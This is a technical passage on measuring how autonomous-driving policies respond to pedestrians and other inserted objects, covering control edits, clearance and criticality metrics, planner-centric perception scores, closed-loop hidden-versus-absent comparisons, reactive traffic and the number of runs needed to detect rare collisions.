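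When an experimenter adds an object to a scene, the matching control is to add an object unrelated to traffic. *Analysis* (Carnegie Mellon University, May 2026) used this control to test the planner from *RAP* (2025), which learns partly from simplified 3D drawings of driving scenes. The researchers inserted stop signs, speed limit signs and school zone signs into camera images. At every speed they tested, these signs changed the plan no more than a sign unrelated to traffic did.

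Obstacles inserted in the same way, such as broken-down cars and large debris, did change the plan, which makes it less likely that this null result occurred because the inserted images were too faint or unrealistic for the planner to detect. CMU's *Problem Statement* offers a better explanation, that RAP's simplified drawings contain no traffic signs. The network's internal features did change when a sign appeared, so the information seems to be lost between perception and planning.

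CMU divided each displacement by the car's speed, so the same displacement gives a smaller result at higher speeds. A displacement of 0.6 meters becomes 0.2 seconds at 3 meters per second but 0.08 seconds at 7.5 meters per second. Part of any apparent decline in reaction at higher speeds could therefore come from the division.

One of CMU's pedestrian tests needs another control. CMU inserted jaywalking pedestrians into 48 scenes and made three versions of each, as its *Method* describes. At 3 meters per second, RAP planned to stop before the pedestrian in 48.6 percent of the edited scenes. When the planner's input also indicated that the car was already braking at 2 meters per second squared, the rate rose to 96.5 percent. CMU concludes that the planner can stop but doesn't brake hard enough based on the image alone. But a car that keeps braking at that rate from 3 meters per second stops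 within 2.25 meters whether or not anyone is in the road. Running the same braking input on the unedited images would show how many of the stops were responses to the pedestrian.

For models that reason in text, the corresponding control is a paraphrase. Manalu and colleagues edited the written reasoning of several driving models and compared the effect of each edit with that of a paraphrase. They first fed each model its own unedited text to check that the insertion procedure worked. In one dataset, deleting the reasoning of one model, AutoVLA, moved its plan 0.45 meters farther than a paraphrase did, and replacing it with meaningless filler moved the plan 0.39 meters farther. Inserting a decision from a different scene moved the plan only 0.01 meters farther. AutoVLA's plan evidently depends on having ordinary text there, but very little on which decision the text contains. Without the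 filler and paraphrase controls, the effect of deletion could have been mistaken for evidence that the model follows its reasoning.

### Relighting as a control

Yang and colleagues also darkened the camera images, reduced their color, and added noise and a blue tint to imitate night. For each of the six policies, they divided the average displacement from removing a pedestrian by the average displacement from this relighting. The ratios were between 0.23 and 0.47, so relighting moved every policy's plan at least twice as far on average as removing the pedestrian did. When they used only edits that the detector had verified, the ratios rose to between 0.30 and 0.64, so failed removals explain only part of the gap.

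The comparison shows that the policies are sensitive to lighting, but it is weaker evidence about how they respond to pedestrians. Removing a pedestrian changes a small region of the image, so it is a much smaller edit than relighting, which changes every pixel. Many of the pedestrians also required no reaction, so the policies were often right to respond little to their removal. It's also debatable whether relighting is a true control edit, since a careful driver may slow down in the dark.

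Darkening the images, which was supposed to be an irrelevant edit, revealed a separate safety problem. Three of the six policies planned to drive faster in the darkened images, by 12, 16 and 37 percent, and their plans passed 0.24 to 0.47 meters closer to the pedestrian.

### Subtracting, dividing or setting a threshold

Evaluators combine an effect with its control in three ways, and each can mislead.

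For each scene, Manalu and colleagues subtract the displacement after a paraphrase from the displacement after a change of meaning. The result is easy to read, but the distances due to noise and to the edit don't simply add. In the single-sample example from the start of this section, an edit that truly moves the endpoint by 1 meter produces an average distance of 1.28 meters. Subtracting the 0.89 meters of noise leaves 0.39 meters, less than half the true effect. Using average squared distances avoids this error if the noise is the same in both comparisons. The average is 2 square meters with the edit and 1 without it, and the square root of the difference is the correct 1 meter.

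Subtraction can also produce negative values. When Manalu and colleagues rewrote the ORION model's stated decision, its plan moved 0.018 meters less than after a paraphrase. This negative value has no meaning as a physical distance and shows only that the two edits disturbed the plan about equally. Subtraction also ignores direction. If a paraphrase moves the endpoint half a meter forward and the edit moves it half a meter back, the difference is zero, although the two plans end a meter apart. Comparing the two plans directly would reveal this gap.

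Dividing an intervention's effect by the control edit's effect, as Yang and colleagues do for their lighting ratio, makes policies with different overall sensitivities easier to compare. But ratios can differ because of either effect. Suppose removing a pedestrian moves the plans of two policies by 0.5 meters each, while relighting moves one by 0.25 meters and the other by 2 meters. The ratios are 2 and 0.25, even though the policies respond to the pedestrian's removal by the same amount. Ratios also become unstable when the control effect is close to zero, a problem Yang and colleagues reduce by averaging over scenes before dividing.

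A threshold, as in Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's relevance score, gives a clear result and guards against treating noise as an effect. But it discards real effects smaller than the threshold, and it only makes sense if the control measures something that could have caused the observed shift. Random sampling, list order and painted-in background all qualify, because they can differ between the original and edited runs.

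Yang and colleagues count a response as avoidance only if, among other conditions, removing the pedestrian moved the plan farther than relighting the scene did. Depending on the policy, this was true in only 4 to 23 percent of 246 scenes from Singapore. But the lighting was the same in the runs with and without the pedestrian, so it cannot explain the difference between them. A policy that responds correctly to a pedestrian could still fail this condition because it is also oversensitive to darkness.

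Manalu and colleagues' camera-blanking ratio also divides one change in the plan by another, but blanking the cameras should change the plan, so it serves as a scale and not as a control edit. Deleting AutoVLA's text moved the plan about 19 percent as far as blanking the cameras did. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's decision gave the same percentage, although it moved the plan farther in meters. The ratio can exceed 100 percent, because removing the record of the car's own motion can move a plan much farther than blanking the cameras. Blank frames are also unlike anything a model sees in normal driving, so part of the response may come from the strange input and not from the loss of information.

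## Measuring whether seeing an object makes the plan safer

A shift above the noise floor is evidence that the policy reacted to the pedestrian, but not that the reaction helped. To find that out, an evaluator compares both plans with the pedestrian's actual position.

### Clearance, time to collision and required deceleration

Clearance is the gap between the planned car and another road user, net of their sizes. Yang and colleagues compute it at each time step $t$ as

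$$c_t = \lVert p_t - q_t\rVert - 1.0\ \text{m} - 0.4\ \text{m},$$

where $p_t$ is the car's planned position and $q_t$ is the pedestrian's position at that moment in the recording. The 1.0 meters stand for half the car's width and the 0.4 meters for the space that a standing adult takes up. A negative value means that the two overlap.

Suppose the pedestrian in the earlier braking example stands 14 meters ahead of the car, which is driving at 8 meters per second. The plan made with the pedestrian visible ends at 10 meters, almost at a standstill, with a clearance of 14 − 10 − 1.4 = 2.6 meters. The blind plan reaches the pedestrian's position after 1.75 seconds, where the clearance is −1.4 meters. The policy that slowed down for an advertising sign made the same two plans, but the sign is beside the road and neither plan touches it. Clearance therefore distinguishes braking for the pedestrian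 from braking for the sign, which displacement could not do.

The time steps have to be short. At half-second intervals, the blind plan puts the car at 12 meters and then at 16, each 2 meters from the pedestrian, so the clearance is 0.6 meters both times and the measurement misses the collision in between. Yang and colleagues use steps of 0.1 seconds. Their formula also treats the car as a disc, although the car in nuScenes is about 4 meters long. If the planned position marks the car's center, the front bumper is 2 meters ahead of it, and the 2.6-meter clearance in the example falls to about 1.6.

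Clearance describes a plan. Time to collision and required deceleration can describe how dangerous the scene is before the policy does anything. *Time to collision* is the time until two road users would touch if both moved as predicted, and it is infinite if they would never touch. *Required deceleration* is the constant braking that would just prevent contact. For a pedestrian at a distance $d$ ahead of a car with speed $v$, Yang and colleagues use

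$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d-2}{v}, \qquad a_{\text{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2(d-2)},$$

with $d$ in meters. The 2 meters allow for the front of the car, and in the second formula $d-2$ never falls below 0.5. The example gives 12 / 8 = 1.5 seconds and 64 / 24 = 2.7 meters per second squared.

At the same time to collision, a faster car has to brake harder. At 16 meters per second with the pedestrian 26 meters ahead, the time to collision is still 1.5 seconds, but the required deceleration doubles to 5.3 meters per second squared. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) classes any time to collision between 1 and 2 seconds as critical, which covers both cars. Its braking scale rates the slower car's situation as only moderate and the faster car's as critical. The *brake threat number*, defined in the review *Criticality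 Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), is the required deceleration divided by the maximum deceleration the car can achieve. At 1 or above, braking alone can't prevent the collision.

Time to collision works poorly for pedestrians. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) applied it to a dataset of simulated accidents. Of the pedestrians it flagged, 99 percent were critical, but it flagged only 3 percent of all critical pedestrians. It missed so many partly because the paper's labels allow for pedestrians suddenly turning toward the car's path, whereas time to collision usually assumes that everyone keeps moving as before. Under that assumption, a pedestrian waiting at the curb has an infinite time to collision until they start walking.

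### Sorting scenes by the blind plan

When a pedestrian requires no reaction, a careful policy's plan hardly changes, so including such scenes in an average makes the policy look inattentive. To separate them out, Yang and colleagues use the blind plan. They count a scene as needing a reaction if the blind plan's clearance ever falls below 1 meter, which they take as the outer edge of a pedestrian's personal space. In these scenes, seeing the pedestrian should change a good policy's plan in a way that increases the clearance. In all other scenes, the plan should stay the same, and any change is either incidental or an overreaction.

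Each policy has its own blind plan, so the set of scenes that need a reaction differs between policies. A policy that would have stopped anyway, perhaps because of a crosswalk, isn't tested on its response to the pedestrian there. This is reasonable for measuring what seeing the pedestrian adds, but two policies' scores can then come from different scenes.

Random sampling can distort how scenes are sorted by whether the blind plan hits the pedestrian. If a policy ignores pedestrians, it might still end its plans at 10 or 16 meters with equal probability. With the pedestrian at 14 meters, the evaluator keeps the scenes in which the blind plan went to 16. The plan made with the pedestrian visible ends at 10 meters in half of those scenes, so the policy appears to have avoided the pedestrian half the time. Using the same random numbers in both runs reduces this bias. An evaluator can also sort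 the scenes with one set of blind plans and measure the effect with another.

### Four readings of a policy

*Hazard sensitivity* measures how much safer the plan becomes, in scenes that need a reaction, when the policy sees the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues average four differences:

$$HS = \tfrac14\left(\Delta A + \Delta C + \Delta T + \tanh \Delta S\right).$$

Each $\Delta$ is the value for the plan made with the pedestrian visible minus the value for the blind plan. $A$ is 1 if the plan never touches the pedestrian and 0 if it does. $C$ is the smallest clearance in meters, limited to between 0 and 1. $T$ is the fraction of the 2.5-second plan that passes before the clearance first drops below 1 meter, or 1 if it never does. $S$ is the average clearance in meters, with anything above 10 counted as 10. The tanh keeps the difference in $S$ between −1 and 1.

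To score the braking example, we extend both plans to 2.5 seconds, with the braking car waiting at 10 meters and the blind plan continuing to 20. Seeing the pedestrian raises $A$ from 0 to 1, $C$ from 0 to 1, $T$ from 0.58 to 1, and $S$ from 4.2 to 5.4 meters. The hazard sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 0.42 + 0.83) / 4 = 0.81. A policy that drives into the pedestrian whether or not it sees them scores 0, and one that gets closer when it sees them scores below 0.

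Yang and colleagues also check whether the benefit grows with danger, using the rank correlation between hazard sensitivity and required deceleration. A positive correlation means that the policy gains more from seeing the pedestrian when the scene requires harder braking.

*Specificity* covers the scenes that need no reaction. With $D_{\text{avg}}$ for the average displacement between the two plans,

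$$SP = e^{-D_{\text{avg}}/0.5\ \text{m}}.$$

A plan that does not move scores 1, and one that moves by half a meter scores 0.37. Yang and colleagues' reference level of 0.8 corresponds to a displacement of only 11 centimeters, so a policy that gives a pedestrian at the curb an extra half meter of room would fall below it.

*Exposure* is the distance the policy plans to drive divided by the distance the human driver covered in the recording. Yang and colleagues take its median over frames in which the human moved at least half a meter.

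Specificity and collision counts can each mislead on their own. A policy that is blind to pedestrians makes the same plan with and without them, so its displacement is 0 and its specificity is a perfect 1, but its hazard sensitivity of 0 shows that it doesn't react to hazards. A policy that never plans more than 5 meters ahead, whatever is in the road, also has a specificity of 1. It has no collisions because it never reaches the pedestrian at 14 meters, so a collision count would rate it as very safe. Its low exposure, meaning that almost none of its scenes need a reaction, shows that it avoids collisions by hardly driving.

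### Results for six policies

Yang and colleagues tested six driving policies: LTF and DiffusionDrive, which use the front camera; DiffusionDriveV2, which also uses laser scans; and SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, which build on language models. They took 246 scenes from the Singapore part of NAVSIM, each with a pedestrian near the car's path. The recorded car was standing still in most scenes, so they ran each scene three times, once with the recorded speed as input and once each with 4 and 8 meters per second. This gave 4,428 combinations of policy, scene and speed.

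The blind plan came within 1 meter of the pedestrian in 787 of these cases. Yang and colleagues count a response as genuine avoidance if seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a meter and raised the average clearance by at least as much. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9 percent) qualified. The median change in clearance was between 0 and 0.03 meters, depending on the policy, and the median planned distance changed by no more than 0.08 meters. The typical plan therefore neither slowed down for the pedestrian nor went around them.

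At recorded speeds, 43 plans gained clearance and 42 lost it. This near tie comes largely from SimLingo, whose plans moved toward the pedestrian in 32 cases and away in 13. The other five policies lost clearance in at most 10 cases combined, and gained it at least twice as often as they lost it. DiffusionDrive rarely reacted, but when it did, its median gain was 2.16 meters.

The readings in the next table come from a different set of images, 236 nuScenes frames with a pedestrian nearby. Alpamayo 1.5 could use 170 of them. The last column gives the share of plans that hit the pedestrian at an input speed of 8 meters per second.

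| Policy | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Growth with danger | Specificity | Collisions, pedestrian visible / removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 7.6% / 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 3.1% / 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 32.1% / 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 11.2% / 11.2% |
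| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 40.5% / 36.6% |
| Human driver | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.13 | – | – |

Hazard sensitivity is close to zero for every policy. DiffusionDriveV2 scores highest, and the upper end of its 95 percent interval is only 0.16. Because the human driver can't be rerun without the pedestrian, Yang and colleagues computed a human reference by substituting the recorded drive for the plan made with the pedestrian visible and comparing it with each policy's blind plan. The result of 0.57 probably overstates what the human gained from seeing the pedestrian, because the human's path may differ from the blind plan for other reasons, such as a red light.

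Alpamayo 1.5 has the highest specificity and almost no hazard sensitivity, which is close to how a blind policy would score. But the model may well detect objects that do not affect its plan. When Manalu and colleagues erased objects that the model had named in its written reasoning, the new reasoning no longer mentioned them. In one example, the reasoning changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, but the planned path stayed about the same. A correct explanation is therefore not evidence that seeing the object made the plan safer.

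Yang and colleagues conclude that collisions depend on how far a policy plans to drive, not on what it perceives. Removing the pedestrian changed the collision rate by at most 3.9 percentage points, and SimLingo, which plans the longest drives, collided most often. But planned distance can't be the whole explanation. AutoVLA collided almost three times as often as Alpamayo 1.5, which plans to drive slightly farther. DiffusionDriveV2 plans longer drives than DiffusionDrive but collided less often. Seeing the pedestrian also halved DiffusionDriveV2's collision rate, although that difference rests on a handful of cases.

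The figures for growth with danger are harder to interpret. When hazard sensitivity is near zero everywhere, its correlation with danger is mostly noise, and the interval for DiffusionDriveV2's 0.23 includes zero. The human value is also low, at 0.13, which Yang and colleagues attribute to drivers yielding at every level of danger and so having little room to yield more. In the most dangerous scenes, seeing the pedestrian may not help at all. At 8 meters per second with a pedestrian 5 meters ahead, the required deceleration is 10.7 meters per second squared, about the most a car can achieve on a dry road. Even a perfect driver would gain little in such scenes if they could only brake, and this would lower the correlation.

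### How far to trust these results

The short horizon of 2.5 seconds matters less in scenes that need a reaction, because the blind plan gets dangerously close to the pedestrian within that time. But as in any open-loop test, a later plan might still have avoided them.

The altered speeds are a bigger concern. Only 53 cases needed a reaction at recorded speeds; the other 734 needed one only because Yang and colleagues changed the speed in the input. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 also receive several past images, and in most scenes these were taken from a stationary car, which contradicts an input speed of 8 meters per second. The pedestrian may also have started to cross because the real car had stopped. The 53 cases at recorded speeds included one genuine avoidance, again 1.9 percent. This agreement is only weakly reassuring, since one success in 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to about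 10 percent.

The definition of genuine avoidance also has a flaw, because it uses average clearance, which increases again after a car drives through a pedestrian. Suppose the policy in the braking example reacts late, brakes at 8 meters per second squared and stops at 12 meters, with 0.6 meters to spare. Its average clearance is 4.2 meters, the same as the blind plan's, so this emergency stop would not count as avoidance. If the policy instead accelerated at 4 meters per second squared and ran the pedestrian over, its average clearance would be 6.0 meters, which would count as avoidance. The 1.9 percent figure could therefore be too low or too high. The finding that the typical plan does not react is more reliable, because an emergency stop would have shortened the planned distance by several meters, and the medians hardly changed.

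Hazard sensitivity scores the late stop better, at about 0.4, because it also counts contact and the smallest clearance. But Yang and colleagues devised the composite themselves and chose to weight its terms equally. The score also depends on how bad the blind plan was. If the blind plan passes half a meter from the pedestrian, $A$ is already 1 and can't improve, so even an ideal reaction scores well below 1. Reporting the four terms separately would show whether a policy prevented collisions or only widened gaps that were already safe.

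Some of the policies were also tested on images unlike their training data. SimLingo was trained in a simulator, and the nuScenes frames differ from the data used to train LTF and the two DiffusionDrive models. This could explain part of the weak response in the table, but not all of it, because AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.02 and 0.01 even though Yang and colleagues classify nuScenes as familiar to both. On the NAVSIM scenes, where genuine avoidance was rare, only SimLingo was outside its training data.

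### Scoring perception errors by their effect on planning

The idea of judging an object by what it does to a plan is older than these tests. It came from a problem in object detection, where standard scores penalize a missed parked car in the distance as heavily as a missed car braking just ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to predict where a car will drive, given a map and the positions of nearby objects. They ran this planner once with the true objects and once with the objects that a detector had reported, and measured how much the predictions differed:

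$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^{*})\,\big\Vert\, p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \hat o)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the planner's probability for each position $x$ at a future time, $o^{*}$ is the list of true objects, and $\hat o$ is the detector's list. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The sum runs over four seconds.

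Philion and colleagues also deleted the true objects one at a time and ranked them by the resulting PKL. This is a scene intervention with a planner as the policy. The objects that mattered most were not always the closest. When they added imaginary objects, the most harmful positions were mostly along the car's likely path. They also showed people pairs of detector errors on which PKL and the standard nuScenes score disagreed, and asked which error was more dangerous. People agreed with PKL in 79 percent of 730 responses, although some comments suggested that not everyone had understood the task. PKL assumes that other road users do not react to the car during those four seconds. Yang and colleagues' clearance makes the same assumption when it uses the pedestrian's recorded path.

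PKL is a form of plan displacement computed on probabilities instead of single paths, and it also doesn't measure whether the change was for better or worse. Li and Yang (2023) argue in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* that the correlation between a change in behavior and its consequences is weak, or even negative in many common cases. In one of their drawings, a car makes a wide detour around a traffic cone that isn't there and only loses time. In another, a perception error shifts the car's path only slightly, but the car hits a real cone.

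Their alternative looks at how the planner values its options. Many conventional planners assign each possible action a utility, a number that rewards progress and subtracts for discomfort, rule violations and collisions. Let $a^{*}$ be the best action given the true scene. Li and Yang compute

$$\text{TIP} = \min_a \Big( \big[\hat U(a^{*}) - \hat U(a)\big] - \big[U(a^{*}) - U(a)\big] \Big),$$

where $U$ is the expected utility given the true scene, $\hat U$ is the expected utility given the perceived scene, and $a$ runs over all the actions that the planner considers. In one of their examples, hitting a cone costs 10 and braking hard costs 5. The real cone is off to the side, so driving on costs nothing and beats braking by 5. The detector places the cone in the car's path, where driving on would cost 10 and loses to braking by 5. The score is −5 − 5 = −10.

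TIP can score missing a distant obstacle as worse than missing a nearer one. Li and Yang hid a stationary obstacle from a car driving at 14 meters per second, which needed about 30 meters to stop. The PKL score got worse the closer the obstacle was. The TIP score was worst at 30 meters, because the car would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 meters even if it had detected the obstacle. By this reasoning, detecting an object matters most when the car has just enough room left to act.

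The evidence for the broader claim is weaker than its wording suggests. The cone drawings are constructed cases, so they can't establish how often behavior and consequences diverge on real roads. Li and Yang found many recorded scenes in which PKL was near zero and TIP was large. In one, a nonexistent vehicle made an already braking car brake far more abruptly while its path hardly changed. But this disagreement doesn't show which score is right. Ten human drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes, and their judgments favored TIP over PKL by 61 to 39 percent, a clear but modest margin.

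TIP also assumes that the planner penalizes the right things. If a planner heavily penalized passing mailboxes, like the deliberately flawed one that Guo and colleagues built, TIP would rate a missed mailbox as a serious error. Li and Yang say that developers must verify the planner before using it this way, and that scores from different planners are not comparable. Relying on the planner's values is acceptable when a trusted planner is used to test a detector. A test of the driving policy itself needs an outside measure, such as clearance, because the policy can't be judged by its own values.

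Newer work on detectors does not use a planner. Kaul and colleagues rate each missed object by the hardest braking it would have required while undetected. Of 3,237 missed objects that required more than 3 meters per second squared, 32 percent had a time to collision above 4 seconds, so a filter based on time alone would have left them out. Many of these objects may not have been real threats, because the method ignores lanes, and about 90 percent of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the method for finding cases to examine more closely, not as proof of safety.

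*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that penalizes a detector for placing an obstacle farther away than it is or for covering only part of it. The combination of this score and the standard nuScenes score correlated at 0.93 with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation, compared with 0.81 for the standard score alone. The correlation is across whole detectors, so it doesn't establish how dangerous it is to miss a particular pedestrian.

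## Measuring collisions and route completion in closed loop

To find out whether a dangerous plan leads to a collision, the evaluator must let the policy drive in closed loop. The simulator carries out the first part of each plan, computes what the car would sense from its new position, and feeds that back to the policy until the run ends. The evaluator can then count crashes instead of measuring distances between plans.

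### Present, hidden or absent

A simulated pedestrian exists both in the simulator's world, where the car can hit them, and in the policy's input. An engineer can leave the scene unmodified, remove the pedestrian from the input alone, or remove them from both, which gives three conditions to compare.

| Condition | Pedestrian in the world | Pedestrian in the policy's input | Can the car hit the pedestrian? |
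|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden | Yes | No | Yes |
| Absent | No | No | No |

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and the evaluator runs this scenario 100 times in each condition. An attentive policy crashes 5 times when the pedestrian is visible, 60 times when the pedestrian is hidden, and never when the pedestrian is absent. A policy that ignores pedestrians crashes 60, 60 and 0 times. Subtracting the number of crashes with the pedestrian visible from the number with the pedestrian hidden shows that seeing the pedestrian prevents 55 crashes for the attentive policy and none for the other.

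Only the hidden condition shows what would have happened if the policy had failed to see a pedestrian who was really there. In the absent condition, the pedestrian is deleted from the world, so the car cannot hit them however badly it drives. Crashes therefore fall to 0 for both policies, from 5 for one and 60 for the other. Comparing only the visible and absent conditions would misleadingly suggest that even the attentive policy drives more safely when it has no pedestrian to look at.

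The absent condition is still useful as a check. The policy receives the same input in the hidden and absent conditions, so with a shared random seed the two runs should match until the car hits the pedestrian or another road user reacts to them. If the runs diverge earlier, the pedestrian probably wasn't fully hidden, perhaps because a shadow remained in the image. The absent runs also provide the rate of crashes unrelated to the pedestrian and a baseline for measuring how much time the policy loses by slowing down.

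Hiding an object from a policy that reads an object list is easy, because the engineer only has to delete one entry at every time step. To hide a pedestrian from a camera-based policy, the simulator must render every frame without the pedestrian but keep them in its collision check. Other simulated drivers should still see the pedestrian. Their braking may warn the policy indirectly, so the comparison measures what seeing the pedestrian directly adds to those cues. The evaluator should count all collisions, including those that don't involve the pedestrian, since a policy that brakes for the pedestrian may cause a rear-end collision.

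A result in *LaWanle* comes close to comparing the hidden and absent conditions. In the simulator HUGSIM, 81 percent of scenarios include vehicles that were not in the original recording. A replay of the recorded human drive cannot react to these vehicles, so it is in effect a driver that can't see them. It scores 0.88 out of 1 without them and 0.15 with them. The drop shows how dangerous the added vehicles are to such a driver, but measuring the benefit of seeing them would also require a matching run by a driver that can see them.

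### Collision rate, route completion and driving score

The collision rate is the share of runs with at least one collision. Route completion is the percentage of the route's length that the car covers. Many benchmarks combine progress and rule-breaking in a driving score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* gives the version that Bench2Drive uses, a benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator:

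$$DS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_{ij}.$$

Here $RC_i$ is the route completion on route $i$, $n$ is the number of routes, and $p_{ij}$ is the penalty factor for the $j$-th of the $m_i$ infractions on that route. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. The benchmark also reports a success rate, the share of routes that the car completes without any infraction.

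The driving score can rank a crash above a safe stop. Suppose a policy sees a pedestrian, stops 40 percent of the way along the route, and never starts again. It scores 40. When the pedestrian is hidden from the policy, it hits them, drives on to the end, and scores 50. Seeing the pedestrian lowered the score by 10 points, although it prevented the collision. An evaluator assessing safety therefore has to report collisions and route completion separately.

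Collision rate and route completion affect each other even when reported separately. Many tests end a run at the first crash, which lowers route completion and keeps the car from reaching later hazards. For example, a policy might hit a pedestrian 200 meters into a 1-kilometer route, and would hit another at 800 meters if it got that far. If an engineer fixes only its reaction to the first pedestrian, the car hits the second instead. The collision rate stays at 100 percent, while route completion rises from 20 to 80 percent. Crashes per kilometer would show the improvement, falling from 5 to 1.25. Recording which object the car hit would show it more directly.

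An intervention that makes a policy stall can appear to improve safety if the evaluator counts only collisions. Some benchmarks therefore penalize slow driving. Under the older CARLA protocol, each minimum-speed infraction multiplies the score by 0.70. Bench2Drive's own protocol reports speed separately and allows more time. The policy Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the CARLA protocol and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's, so driving scores are comparable only when the protocols match.

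### Why paired runs drift apart

In an open-loop test, the original and edited runs differ only in one object. In closed loop, this is true only until the car first behaves differently. From then on, the car is in a different place, the policy receives different images, and other drivers respond to a different situation. If hiding a pedestrian lets the car reach the next traffic light four seconds earlier, it may catch a green light it would otherwise have missed. A crash at the following junction would then be a consequence of hiding the pedestrian, but it wouldn't be evidence of how the policy responds to pedestrians.

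*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* describes a similar chain of events, in which a car that drives slightly too slowly misses a green light, waits through the red, collects penalties for slow driving and runs out of time. The paper offers this as a possible explanation of closed-loop failures but does not test it.

*LaWanle* measured how small an initial change can be and still affect the outcome of a drive. It tested driving models on turns at junctions, in simulators built from real recordings. It first checked that an intervention that changed nothing reproduced the stored run exactly. It then rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered a junction. With the car turned toward the inside of the bend, one model, garage, failed 3 of 17 turns that it had otherwise passed. Another model, WA-JEPA, failed 14 of 44 when the car pointed toward the outside. Shifting the car sideways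 by 5 centimeters caused only one failure in 176 runs.

Small differences don't always grow. When the car's heading or speed was changed 25 meters before the junction, the models had corrected the difference by the time they were 10 meters away. Each model also attempted each turn from eight slightly different starting points. Depending on the model, it passed from some and failed from others on 23 to 41 percent of the turns, except for AutoVLA, which had mixed results on 69 percent. On the remaining turns, a model passed from all eight points or from none. Passing and failing runs were similar on the approach and diverged inside the junction. The same small edit can therefore have no lasting effect on a straight road but change the outcome at a junction.

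Short runs leave less time for unrelated events to affect the result. An evaluator can save the simulator's state just before the pedestrian comes into view, start the visible and hidden runs from that state, and stop them a few seconds after the car has passed. Using the same random seed for both runs also helps at first, but once the runs diverge, the same random number may be used for a different decision, such as whether another driver changes lanes.

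The outcome depends on the whole system, including the controller, the software that turns a plan into steering and braking. When *LaWanle* replaced the controller on one benchmark, its own policy passed only half as many undisturbed turns. The visible and hidden runs must therefore use the same controller, and the measured benefit may not carry over to a car with a different one.

### Why other traffic must react

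Simulators that replay a recording move the other road users along their recorded paths, whatever the tested car does. This can distort the result of an intervention. Suppose an engineer adds a pedestrian to a recording in which the human driver kept going at 10 meters per second with another car close behind. A policy that sees the pedestrian brakes, and the replayed car behind drives into it, though a simulated driver who reacted would have braked too. A policy that doesn't see the pedestrian hits the pedestrian. Both policies crash, so seeing the pedestrian appears to have no benefit.

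Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, also point out that replayed traffic doesn't respond to the car's actions, so a policy can learn to wait for a gap that the recording is certain to provide. They therefore trained their policy among simulated drivers who react. They still tested it with replayed traffic because, they argue, a poor result in reactive traffic could come from either the policy or an inaccurate model of the other drivers. *DriveE2E* (2025) also replays the other traffic, and warns that reactive traffic models may be unstable or unrealistic.

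This is a reasonable argument for using replay to rank policies on a repeatable test. It's weaker for comparing the visible and hidden conditions, because the recorded traffic fits only one of them. Which one depends on whether the human driver had to deal with the object in the recording. Reactive traffic also adds errors, so an evaluator should check whether the result holds under more than one traffic model. Excluding crashes in which another vehicle hits the stationary test car removes some of the false collisions that replay produces, but not those that occur while the car is still slowing down.

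Scores depend on how the traffic behaves. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies first among drivers who follow a standard distance-keeping rule, then among drivers generated to create dangerous situations. RAP's driving score fell from 60.0 to 51.8, DiffusionDrive's from 45.3 to 38.7, and DiffusionDriveV2's from 31.9 to 28.2. The ranking stayed the same, but the drops ranged from about 4 to 8 points. An intervention effect of that size might therefore depend on the choice of traffic model.

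### How many runs a rare outcome needs

Crashes are rare in ordinary driving, even for mediocre policies, so most runs tell the evaluator little. If the true collision rates in two conditions are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent runs needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For collision rates of 2 and 4 percent, the formula gives about 1,140 runs per condition.

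Bench2Drive has 220 routes. If seeing an object lowered the collision rate from 4 to 2 percent, an evaluator who ran each route once per condition would expect about 9 collisions with the object hidden and 4 with it visible, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 220 runs per condition and a collision rate of 2 percent in one condition, the rate in the other would have to be nearly 8 percent for the evaluator to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even after 100 runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

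Choosing scenes that require a reaction makes the effect larger, so the test needs fewer runs. Distinguishing a collision rate of 10 percent from one of 50 percent takes about 17 runs per condition by the same formula, although the approximation is rough for such small numbers. Pairing the runs can reduce the number further if the analysis uses a test for paired crash outcomes. But 100 runs of one scenario with slightly shifted starting positions mainly show how reliably the policy handles that scenario, because they are not independent traffic situations.

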